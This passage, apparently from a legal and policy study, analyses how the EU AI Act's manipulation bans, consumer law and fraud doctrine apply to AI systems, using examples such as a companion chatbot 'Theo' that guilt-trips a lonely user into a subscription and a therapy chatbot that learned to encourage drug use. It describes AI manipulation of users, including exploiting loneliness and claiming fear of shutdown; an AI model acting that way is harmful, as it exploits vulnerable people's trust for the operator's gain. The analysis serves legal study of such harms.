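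The final text is narrower in one respect, because the harm must be significant, which the proposal did not require. The Act covers many more methods of influence than the proposal did, but not when their effects are minor.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording. A company may not supply or use an AI system in the EU if:

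1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

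The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission explained them two days after the bans took effect, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Versions in all the EU's official languages followed on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

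People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the Act's duties for users. The Commission does not count crime as purely personal, so a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice cannot claim the exemption.

A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example through a sound too quiet to notice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission would usually excuse a chatbot that invents facts by accident if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. This exemption depends on the company's conduct, whereas philosophers who distinguish errors from deception look at what the system itself treats as true.

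A manipulative technique is one that is designed or objectively aims to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. The Commission does not require the technique to be hidden. The ban can apply even if the person knows about the influence, provided she can't control or resist it. An AI companion that openly makes its user feel guilty could therefore qualify as manipulative.

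**Distortion.** An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Authorities should normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but when a system tailors its influence to individuals, they may consider a particular person instead. Looking only at the average user could miss cases like the simulated therapist that gave the average user sound advice but learned to encourage drug use in 2% of its users.

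Authorities do not have to prove that the system changed any particular person's decision, because the Commission considers it enough that the system is capable of doing so. For the shop assistant that mentions low stock to anxious customers, the rise in kettle sales would be good evidence of that capability.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be significant. The harm would surely qualify if fifty people each lost €20,000 to a dishonest chatbot, but probably not if half a million each paid €2 too much for a kettle.

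The ban applies even if the harm has not happened yet, as long as it is reasonably likely. It matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Because the test is what the company could have foreseen, it gains less by refusing to read its own chat logs.

### The word "purposefully"

The European Commission says the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for instance because their training data contained a lot of manipulation or because manipulative answers earned better ratings. The remark about low stock could therefore count, even though nobody at the kettle shop planned it. The Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which defines a system's intent by how the system works. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", the technique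 doesn't count as purposeful, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

A court could read the article differently. The words "objective, or the effect" apply to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" applies to the technique. A company could argue that "purposefully" would add nothing if the ban didn't require somebody to have had a purpose. It could also quote the Commission's view that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

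The Commission's reading is still the better one. The Act defines an AI system as something that can have "explicit or implicit objectives", so it already attributes aims to software. The kettle assistant's remark is hardly incidental either, because the assistant learned to make it by being rewarded for sales. A rule that required a human purpose would excuse companies whose systems learn during training to manipulate people, which is one of the more likely ways AI manipulation could arise.

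### A case on each side of the line

In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise hard without resting or drinking water. The chatbot is illegal, even though the company meant well, if the company could expect some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack but did not take suitable precautions.

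In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel irritable for a few weeks, but the health benefits outweigh this, so the Commission considers significant harm unlikely and the chatbot legal.

The second example is harder to accept if the ban is meant to protect autonomy, as the Commission says. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal influence can object to the method even if she is glad to have quit. Under the article, such process harm is necessary for a violation but not sufficient. She would have no such objection if she had consented, and the Commission separately describes a language-learning system whose subliminal techniques are not manipulative because users know about them and freely choose them.

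### Why personalised advertising is not automatically manipulative

The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A runner who sees an advertisement for running shoes, for example, may learn something useful, and she can recognise the advertisement and ignore it. The Commission adds that using AI to personalise advertisements is not inherently manipulative if the advertisements do not use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This is nearly circular, so the Commission's examples are more helpful. A shop manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, but it breaks the ban only if significant harm is reasonably likely.

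The Commission also suggests that persuasion benefits both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a poor test, because an honest salesman can sell someone a car she later regrets buying, and the chatbot that helps people stop smoking does so by a method they can't detect.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, and thereby distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique. Authorities also do not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that these vulnerabilities already make such decisions harder.

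One of the European Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Another is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Software that disadvantages poor people through an accidental bias does not automatically exploit them, but it may if the company knows that the software unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing.

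A "specific" situation means belonging to a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty, migrants or people with too much debt. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits a lonely 40-year-old would therefore be banned only if it broke Article 5(1)(a), while the same app might break Article 5(1)(b) if it exploited the immaturity of a lonely 14-year-old. Counting debt but not loneliness seems odd, since loneliness may make someone much easier for a companion app to exploit than debt does.

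### What the article leaves out

The two bans match the 2019 rule's six verbs unevenly.

| Effect | Covered if significant harm is likely | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | False information that leads someone into a harmful decision | A lie that changes no decision |
| Manipulation | Techniques that undermine a person's ability to decide | A remark that hurries someone into buying a kettle |
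| Conditioning | Addictive rewards that exploit children, or emotional cues that make adults dependent | A habit that costs an adult only some time |
| Coercion | Pressure that exploits age, disability or poverty | A clear threat to an adult outside those groups |
| Herding | Fake accounts that deceive a group of people | Honest advice that leads everyone to the same mistake |
| Subordination | Nothing, unless the system also uses one of the methods above | Software that ends someone's work without reasons or appeal |

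Coercion is hard to fit under the ban because a threat can leave a person's reasoning intact. The Commission mentions coercion when it explains what distorting behaviour means, but Article 5(1)(a) still requires one of the three techniques, and a plain threat is not one of them.

The ban on manipulation doesn't cover subordination, because a person can be subordinated without anyone distorting their decisions. Other parts of Article 5 help a little. One forbids most systems that infer workers' emotions, and another forbids certain kinds of social scoring, such as penalising people out of proportion to what they did. Neither gives a courier who loses her account an explanation or a way to challenge the decision.

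### When enforcement began, and who is responsible

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines gave 2 August 2025 as the start of enforcement, but its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026.

The regulation supports the later date. Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, says that everything applies from 2 August 2026 except the parts it lists. These exceptions include the chapters on governance and penalties, which apply from 2 August 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out soon after the guidelines appeared that they do not include Chapter IX, which gives authorities their powers to investigate. The penalty rules therefore applied for a year before authorities had the Act's investigative powers. The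 Commission said that, in the meantime, people affected by a banned system could still ask a national court to stop it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million.

The Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission. A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore normally go to the AI Office, and one about a shop's own sales assistant would go to a national authority. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act,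 the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but there must be an authority to receive the complaint. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Commission reported in May 2026 that they were still doing so.

### The 2026 review and two new bans

The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year. In its first review, published in May 2026, it saw no immediate need to change the bans on manipulation. It concluded that they already cover the most harmful uses of dark patterns and addictive design, and may cover the most harmful AI companions and self-help chatbots. It will monitor all of these. It will also monitor AI-assisted scams, because whether the bans cover them depends partly on how much money national authorities think a victim must lose.

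The European Commission consulted member states, most of which wanted no changes yet. It received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than 10% of them proposed further bans. It also examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. These reports came mainly from media coverage and ended in May 2025, a year before the review appeared. They are weak evidence about manipulation in particular, because people who don't notice an influence are unlikely to report it. The Commission said there was too little practical experience for a fuller assessment.

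In its review, the European Commission found one possible gap, in sexual deepfakes. Its 2025 guidelines had used AI-generated child abuse material to illustrate harm under Article 5(1)(b), but in the review it concluded that neither manipulation ban covers such material, because the system doesn't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The later view is more faithful to the article, but the reversal shows that companies can't rely completely on the examples in the guidelines.

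The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) closed the gap with two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks these bans if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them only by using a system to make such material.

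Suppose a man makes a sexual image of a teacher to blackmail her. The Commission doesn't treat crime as purely personal, so he would break the new ban by making the image, before he threatened her or she responded. Authorities would not have to show that he distorted a decision or caused significant harm.

### Bans in Texas and China

Other governments have chosen different conditions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed or made a different decision, so in that respect it is easier to break than Article 5. But it requires intent, which would probably excuse the maker of the health chatbot that learned by itself to recommend dangerous exercise.

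In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots. The draft forbade providers to design them with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. This ban addresses conditioning more directly than Article 5 does. But a company that keeps switching to whichever version of its chatbot brings more users back could say that addiction was never its goal.

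### Whether the harm threshold leaves the ban nearly empty

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions for a violation are hard to meet and include some highly subjective elements. Arguably, the bans cover almost nothing a respectable company would be tempted to do. The chatbot that got 61% of readers to choose a sponsored book would be legal, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Companion apps that delay a user's goodbye by a minute and a half would very likely be legal too, unless the delay contributed to a serious dependence. The clearest violations are practices such as voice-cloning fraud, which is already a crime.

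Defenders of the threshold can reply that a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover should be reserved for serious cases. Without the threshold, a regulator might have to decide whether every flattering chatbot and countdown timer is manipulative, although philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is. The ban also lets an authority act before anyone is hurt, and it covers some harm that other rules might miss. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn to encourage drug use in a few susceptible users without fraud or even carelessness by any employee, but its maker could still break Article 5.

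This reply shows that the ban does prohibit some practices, but it does less to answer the complaint that a law meant to protect autonomy mostly protects people from injury. Defenders can add that consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, with no threshold of significant harm. Consumer law may well protect the anxious customer who buys a kettle, but it doesn't help someone whose chatbot has secret instructions to argue against her views on basic income, because she buys nothing and may suffer no harm that Article 5 would count.

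## Laws that apply whether a person or a machine does the wrong

The older laws that may protect the anxious kettle buyer would apply equally if a human salesman had hurried her. They differ in what she must prove about the wrongdoer's state of mind, her loss, and her relationship with the seller.

### Fraud, threats and misplaced trust

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company had told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam. The company still needed official permission, which the directors honestly expected to get but which was mostly refused. An investor who lost money sued for deceit and failed. The House of Lords held that a person commits fraud only if he knows his statement is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. The victim must also have relied on the statement and lost something as a result. American courts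 require much the same, so fraud is hard to prove against a company whose chatbot tells a customer something false that no employee has read.

An honest but careless speaker may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a relationship in which the speaker owes the listener a duty of care, such as that between an airline and a passenger who asks about its fares.

The crime of extortion is called blackmail in English law. Under the Theft Act 1968, a person commits it by making an unwarranted demand with menaces, in order to gain something or cause a loss. The crime is complete once he makes the demand, whereas most philosophers would say he has coerced nobody until the victim gives in. In contract law, duress lets someone cancel an agreement that she made under illegitimate pressure. If the pressure was economic, she normally has to show that she had no reasonable alternative.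 Judges use something like Wertheimer's moral baseline to decide which pressure is illegitimate.

Undue influence often concerns trust rather than fear. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and given it nearly everything she owned. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered what was left of her gifts if she had sued sooner, although the superior had neither deceived her nor pressed her beyond what the vows required. English courts presume undue influence when someone gives a trusted person a gift that ordinary motives don't explain. The recipient must then show that the giver decided freely, and the giver doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exploit them. This doctrine comes closer than the other older ones to covering emotional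 dependence on a companion app, though judges developed it for people who trusted priests, solicitors and parents.

### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net".

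A practice is misleading if it gives false information, presents true information deceptively or leaves out something important, and is likely to make an average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. It is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to impair her freedom of choice significantly and lead her to such a decision. "Undue influence" here, unlike in *Allcard*, means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. She needn't have trusted the business beforehand.

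The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger unless she buys.

Under EU law, a commercial practice can be misleading whatever the company's intent and however small the customer's loss. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a departing customer the wrong end date for a billing period, which left him with a small extra charge. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was a single unintended mistake that affected one person.

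The kettle case is harder because the remark about low stock was true. *Compass Banca* (2024) concerned an Italian lender that offered loans together with unrelated insurance. The court accepted that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, but it did not treat framing an offer in a particular way as automatically unfair. An authority would have to show that the remark was likely to materially distort customers' decisions. The rise in sales to anxious customers would be good evidence here too, particularly if the shop restocks every Monday and the assistant doesn't mention it.

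### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them.

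A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If half a million people each paid $2 too much for a kettle, the $1 million total could count, though it probably wouldn't under the AI Act. The FTC also wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which limits what it can do about companion apps.

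| Law | State of mind | Harm | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (civil) | Knowledge or recklessness | Loss through relying on the statement | None |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness | Loss through relying on the statement | One that creates a duty of care |
| Extortion | Aim of gaining something or causing a loss | None | None |
| Duress | No separate requirement | A contract made under illegitimate pressure | None |
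| Undue influence, when presumed | None | A gift or bargain that needs explaining | Trust or dependence |
| 2005 directive | None | None, if the practice is likely to change a decision | Business and consumer |
| Section 5, deception | None | None, if the claim is likely to affect a choice | Business and consumer |
| Section 5, unfairness | None | Substantial in total, or likely to be | Business and consumer |

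### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly instead of through 27 national laws. The regulation would keep the substance of the old rules and add a chapter on digital practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls the name "Digital Fairness Act" a misnomer because the act would cover shops as well as websites.

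Article 10 would forbid businesses to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similarly worded ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. A breach would automatically count as unfair, so authorities wouldn't also have to apply the general test for unfairness.

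The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add ten dark patterns to the list of practices that are always unfair, bringing the list to 62. They include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Whether the scarcity ban would cover a true statement that only three kettles are left depends on how the final text defines the practice.

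The proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Article 17 of the proposal lists features such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. A leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to keep people talking, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the most part, companies would have to let users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) reports that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. An off switch helps people who already know they have a problem, but someone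 who has come to depend on an AI companion is unlikely to look for one.

Article 26 concerns software, such as AI shopping agents, that makes contracts for consumers. When consumers first use an agent, they must choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above €100), or none, and they can change their choice at any time. If the agent's provider earns a commission from the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for approval, whatever the consumer chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) points out that this would let agents funded by subscriptions, but not those funded by commissions, act alone. Financial services are exempt.

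This rule gives companies a reason to avoid conflicts of interest, which is probably its main benefit. The disclosure itself may have as little effect as the "Sponsored" label had in the e-book experiment, and the runner may approve the shoes anyway.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which it would fully bind businesses by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

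### One guilt trip from three sources

Suppose Lena has confided in "Theo", a companion on her phone, every night for a year. At eleven one evening she says goodnight, and Theo replies, "You're leaving me too? I'll be alone until you come back. With Premium we could talk all night." She stays for an hour and buys a €15 monthly subscription.

The same message could come from three sources. In the first case, Theo is a chatbot that learned to answer this way because such answers sold subscriptions, and nobody at the company has read the message. In the second, a copywriter wrote it for a fixed page that appears when any user logs out. In the third, a man paid on commission types it. Lena knows in each case what she is dealing with.

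**Fraud** is a poor fit for these cases. The copywriter knows that nobody will be waiting alone, but Lena probably never believed that a web page would be lonely without her. The man on commission may be telling the truth about being lonely. It is hardest to hold anyone responsible for the chatbot's claim, though a court might call its makers reckless if they had seen research on such replies and deliberately avoided checking their own product.

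**Extortion and duress** don't apply, because making someone feel guilty isn't an illegitimate threat. They would apply if the reply contained a threat to publish what Lena had confided unless she subscribed.

**Undue influence** depends on the relationship. A claim against a man Lena had confided in for a year would be fairly ordinary, while a log-out page would give her no claim. The chatbot falls between them. The company could argue that Lena trusted Theo and never thought about the company. But the company designed Theo to win her trust and receives the money, much as the sisterhood benefited from its members' obedience to their superior. A court should therefore treat her trust in Theo as enough of a relationship. Her difficulty is that a €15 subscription hardly needs explaining, whereas spending €6,000 on virtual gifts for Theo would.

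**The 2005 directive** can apply to all three, and the €15 amount does not prevent this. Buying the subscription was a "transactional decision", the kind of choice the directive protects. Staying was also one under an interpretation that, as Sibony and colleagues note, the Digital Fairness Act would write into the text. An authority would have to show that the message was likely to significantly impair users' freedom of choice. The company could reply that most people who get such a message just say goodbye again.

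One factor in the test for aggressive practices is whether the business knowingly exploited a serious misfortune. If Lena had told Theo about her divorce, the man on commission would know about it, the page would not, and the chatbot would have it on record even though no employee had read it. That record should count as the company's knowledge. Otherwise, companies could use what people confide against them and escape this part of the test by having software read it instead of employees.

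If the man had written, "I'll lose my job unless you subscribe", the company would have broken the directive automatically, even if he was telling the truth. The outcome would be less certain if the chatbot had written, "They'll switch me off unless you subscribe", since software has no job or livelihood. An authority would have to rely on the general test, or show that the chatbot's claim was false.

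**Section 5** is harder to use here. Lena knows what Theo is, so the FTC would have to show that reasonable users might still believe Theo suffers, and that this belief affected their choices. The agency could instead argue that the message was unfair. If 200,000 people each bought a $15 subscription after such a message, the $3 million they spent would probably count as substantial injury. But users could have closed the app, so the agency would have to argue that lonely people can't reasonably avoid a message aimed at their loneliness.

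**The AI Act** could apply only to the chatbot, because a fixed page and a man on commission aren't AI systems. But losing €15 and staying up late fall far short of the significant harm it requires. A year of such nights might meet that requirement if it left Lena seriously dependent.

| | Chatbot | Fixed page | Paid human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Unlikely, unless the company was reckless | Unlikely, because she didn't believe it | Only if he lied and she relied on it |
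| Extortion or duress | No | No | No |
| Undue influence | Possible, for larger sums | No | Yes, for larger sums |
| 2005 directive | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Section 5 | Possible, but difficult | Possible, but difficult | Possible, but difficult |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Probably | Probably | Probably in the app, but not by telephone |

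The proposed Article 10 would still treat the paid human differently depending on whether he typed or phoned, but the general ban on aggressive practices would cover him in both cases.

Consumer law doesn't cover manipulation outside commerce. Suppose a religious movement gives its members a free chatbot that makes them feel guilty for eating, and some of them fast until they collapse. Nobody has sold them anything, so the 2005 directive is unlikely to apply. Article 5 of the AI Act could apply, because it covers any organisation that uses such a system, whether or not anyone pays for it.

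### What courts and regulators have done

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, writing that it "makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

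The FTC has brought cases over fake messages without needing a law about bots, because the deception would have been the same if employees had typed every message. In its 2014 complaint against JDI Dating, the agency alleged that people with free accounts on the company's websites received messages from interested strangers nearby and had to pay to answer. Nearly all of these strangers were "Virtual Cupids", fake profiles that the company ran. JDI settled for $616,165. In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney made a similar complaint about NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. They alleged that it sent users fake messages and then sold subscriptions that promised to reveal who had written them. NGL settled for $5 million.

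The agency has also acted against ordinary web pages that pressure people. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Under the settlement, Amazon can no longer make people decline Prime by clicking a button that says they don't want free shipping. Such a button is a milder form of the pressure in Theo's message, since it makes refusing look foolish.

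For AI companions, the FTC has so far relied mainly on a different power, which lets it demand information from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Three months later, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, because it no longer thought the complaint had met the legal requirements. Section 5 clearly covers a company that sends its customers false messages, but the FTC is now less willing to hold a company responsible for what others might do with its tool.

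The best-known case about a companion chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the developer of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters and had spent his snack money on a subscription. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability, negligence and a claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York.

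The settlements compensated families without a judgment on whether the app was defective or had caused any death. Judge Conway's order is therefore evidence that general law can apply to an AI companion, but it does not show that the law will apply. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's developer in the same month, relying partly on the state's general consumer law.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million in 2025 for failures that included a lack of adequate age checks. The authority relied on the GDPR, so it didn't have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone.

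Courts have also begun to decide who is legally treated as acting when an AI agent does something. In August 2026, a US appeals court set aside an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent under a 1986 computer fraud statute. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

### The law of the horse

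Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse" (1996), Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, objected to treating it as a separate legal subject. Many court cases concern horse sales, and others concern people kicked by horses, but he argued that a course collecting these cases would miss the principles that connect them. He thought students should learn contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and apply them to horses. Easterbrook also doubted that lawmakers understood the new technology well enough to write good rules for it.

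Lawrence Lessig's reply, "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach" (1999), argued that law is one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, markets and architecture, his term for how the physical or digital world is built. In 1999, a rule against selling pornography to children protected fewer children online than in shops, because a shopkeeper could usually see that a customer was ten and a website operator could not. Lawmakers who wanted the same protection online would have to change the software or the rule.

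Easterbrook's argument fits the Air Canada case well, because the tribunal needed only the ordinary law of misrepresentation. Lessig's argument fits the case of Theo better. A human companion gets tired, has a conscience and can talk to only a limited number of lonely people a night. Lawmakers never had to require these limits, and a chatbot has none of them.

### Whether the wrong depends on the tool

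The case for neutral rules starts from the claim that the same wrong deserves the same rule, whatever tool someone uses. This is plainly right about JDI Dating's fake admirers, because subscribers would have lost the same money whether a person or a machine sent the messages.

A neutral rule is less obviously right for appeals to guilt. When the man on commission says he will be alone, Lena may learn something true about him. When a chatbot says it, she probably learns only what sells subscriptions. But a neutral rule can account for this difference by requiring that the statement be true and that using it be fair. Unlike a rule about AI, it would also cover a man on commission who pretends to be lonely.

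Some duties make sense only for machines. A human shop assistant, for example, has no need to announce that he is human. This is a reason for special rules about disclosure, but it does not justify different rules about lying.

### Whether special rules leave arbitrary gaps

Defenders of neutral rules also say that a law about one technology does not cover the same conduct carried out by other means. The worked case supports them, since Article 5 could never apply to the log-out page, however much harm it did. A company might even replace a language model with a long list of prepared messages to escape the Act.

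Existing law has often avoided this problem by banning conduct regardless of who or what carries it out. For example, the EU has long banned subliminal techniques in television advertising (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A broadcaster breaks that rule whether an editor or an AI system inserts the hidden image.

However, general laws also have arbitrary gaps, often because lawmakers had only humans in mind. The ban on saying that one's livelihood depends on a sale doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that says it fears being switched off. English criminal law had a similar gap when the machine was the one being deceived. Lawyers doubted that anyone could deceive a machine, because it has no mind, so a person who gave false card details to an automated system might escape a charge of deception. Parliament fixed this in the Fraud Act 2006 by covering false representations made to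 a device, with or without human involvement. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports a similar argument by law professor Christoph Busch that lawmakers must adapt consumer law for purchases that machines carry out.

Lawmakers can avoid many of these gaps if they define a system by what it does. The Digital Fairness Act defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. Dolejš notes that this definition is independent of the AI Act's, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

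### When nobody intended the result

Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that older laws require a guilty mind, which may not exist when a machine does the wrong. Fraud and extortion do require one. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court had to decide what one side had known, and it looked at the programmer's state of mind because the software did only what he had written. That approach works poorly for a chatbot that has learned to say things no programmer wrote.

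Most of the laws that cover manipulation don't require intent. The cable company in *UPC Magyarország* had made a mistake, and the superior in *Allcard* hadn't deceived anyone. A lack of intent is therefore a good reason to use consumer law instead of fraud law, but a weak reason to write new law. It may also be right that nobody is guilty of a serious crime if nobody knew or should have known what the software was doing.

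### Whether the proof is harder

Anyone can photograph the log-out page, which is the same for everybody. Theo's message appeared once, on Lena's phone, and the company holds the only other copy. The man on commission also writes in private, but he can testify about his instructions. A chatbot's behaviour comes from training, and even its developer may be unable to explain why it produced those words.

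EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* warns that proving manipulation in court takes years and that new manipulative features appear faster than regulators can deal with them. Domínguez de Olazábal makes the related point that existing law often already prohibits dark patterns but has failed to stop them. Her evidence supports the new blacklist, since an authority can check for a fake notification far more quickly than it can show that an average consumer's judgement was impaired. Her evidence doesn't show that the list should apply only to AI.

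Lawmakers can also make proof easier without singling out AI. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software as well as physical goods. If the victim shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect exists. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, such as an illness caused by an AI companion, but not purely financial loss, such as Lena's €15. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

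Scale is an even weaker reason for separate prohibitions, because the FTC can already add up small losses and a fine based on turnover grows with the company. But scale strengthens the case for finding problems early, since a chatbot can send a million people the same kind of message before an authority receives the first complaint.

### Duties before anyone is harmed

The case for AI-specific rules is much stronger for prevention. The laws on fraud and undue influence help people only after someone has wronged them, and a user attached to her companion may never complain. A court can order a company to pay Lena, but a ruling on one night's message doesn't establish how the company should test the next version of Theo.

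A chatbot can go through tests that would be impossible for a human employee. Suppose Theo answers one goodbye in 1,000 with a guilt trip. If the company simulates *n* independent goodbyes, the chance of seeing at least one guilt trip is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000. A company can run 3,000 simulated conversations overnight, and at a million goodbyes a day it would otherwise send a thousand guilt trips daily. Nobody could put a man on commission through the same test, but his employer can train him and tell him to stop. A duty to run such tests therefore has to be specific to software that generates its own messages.

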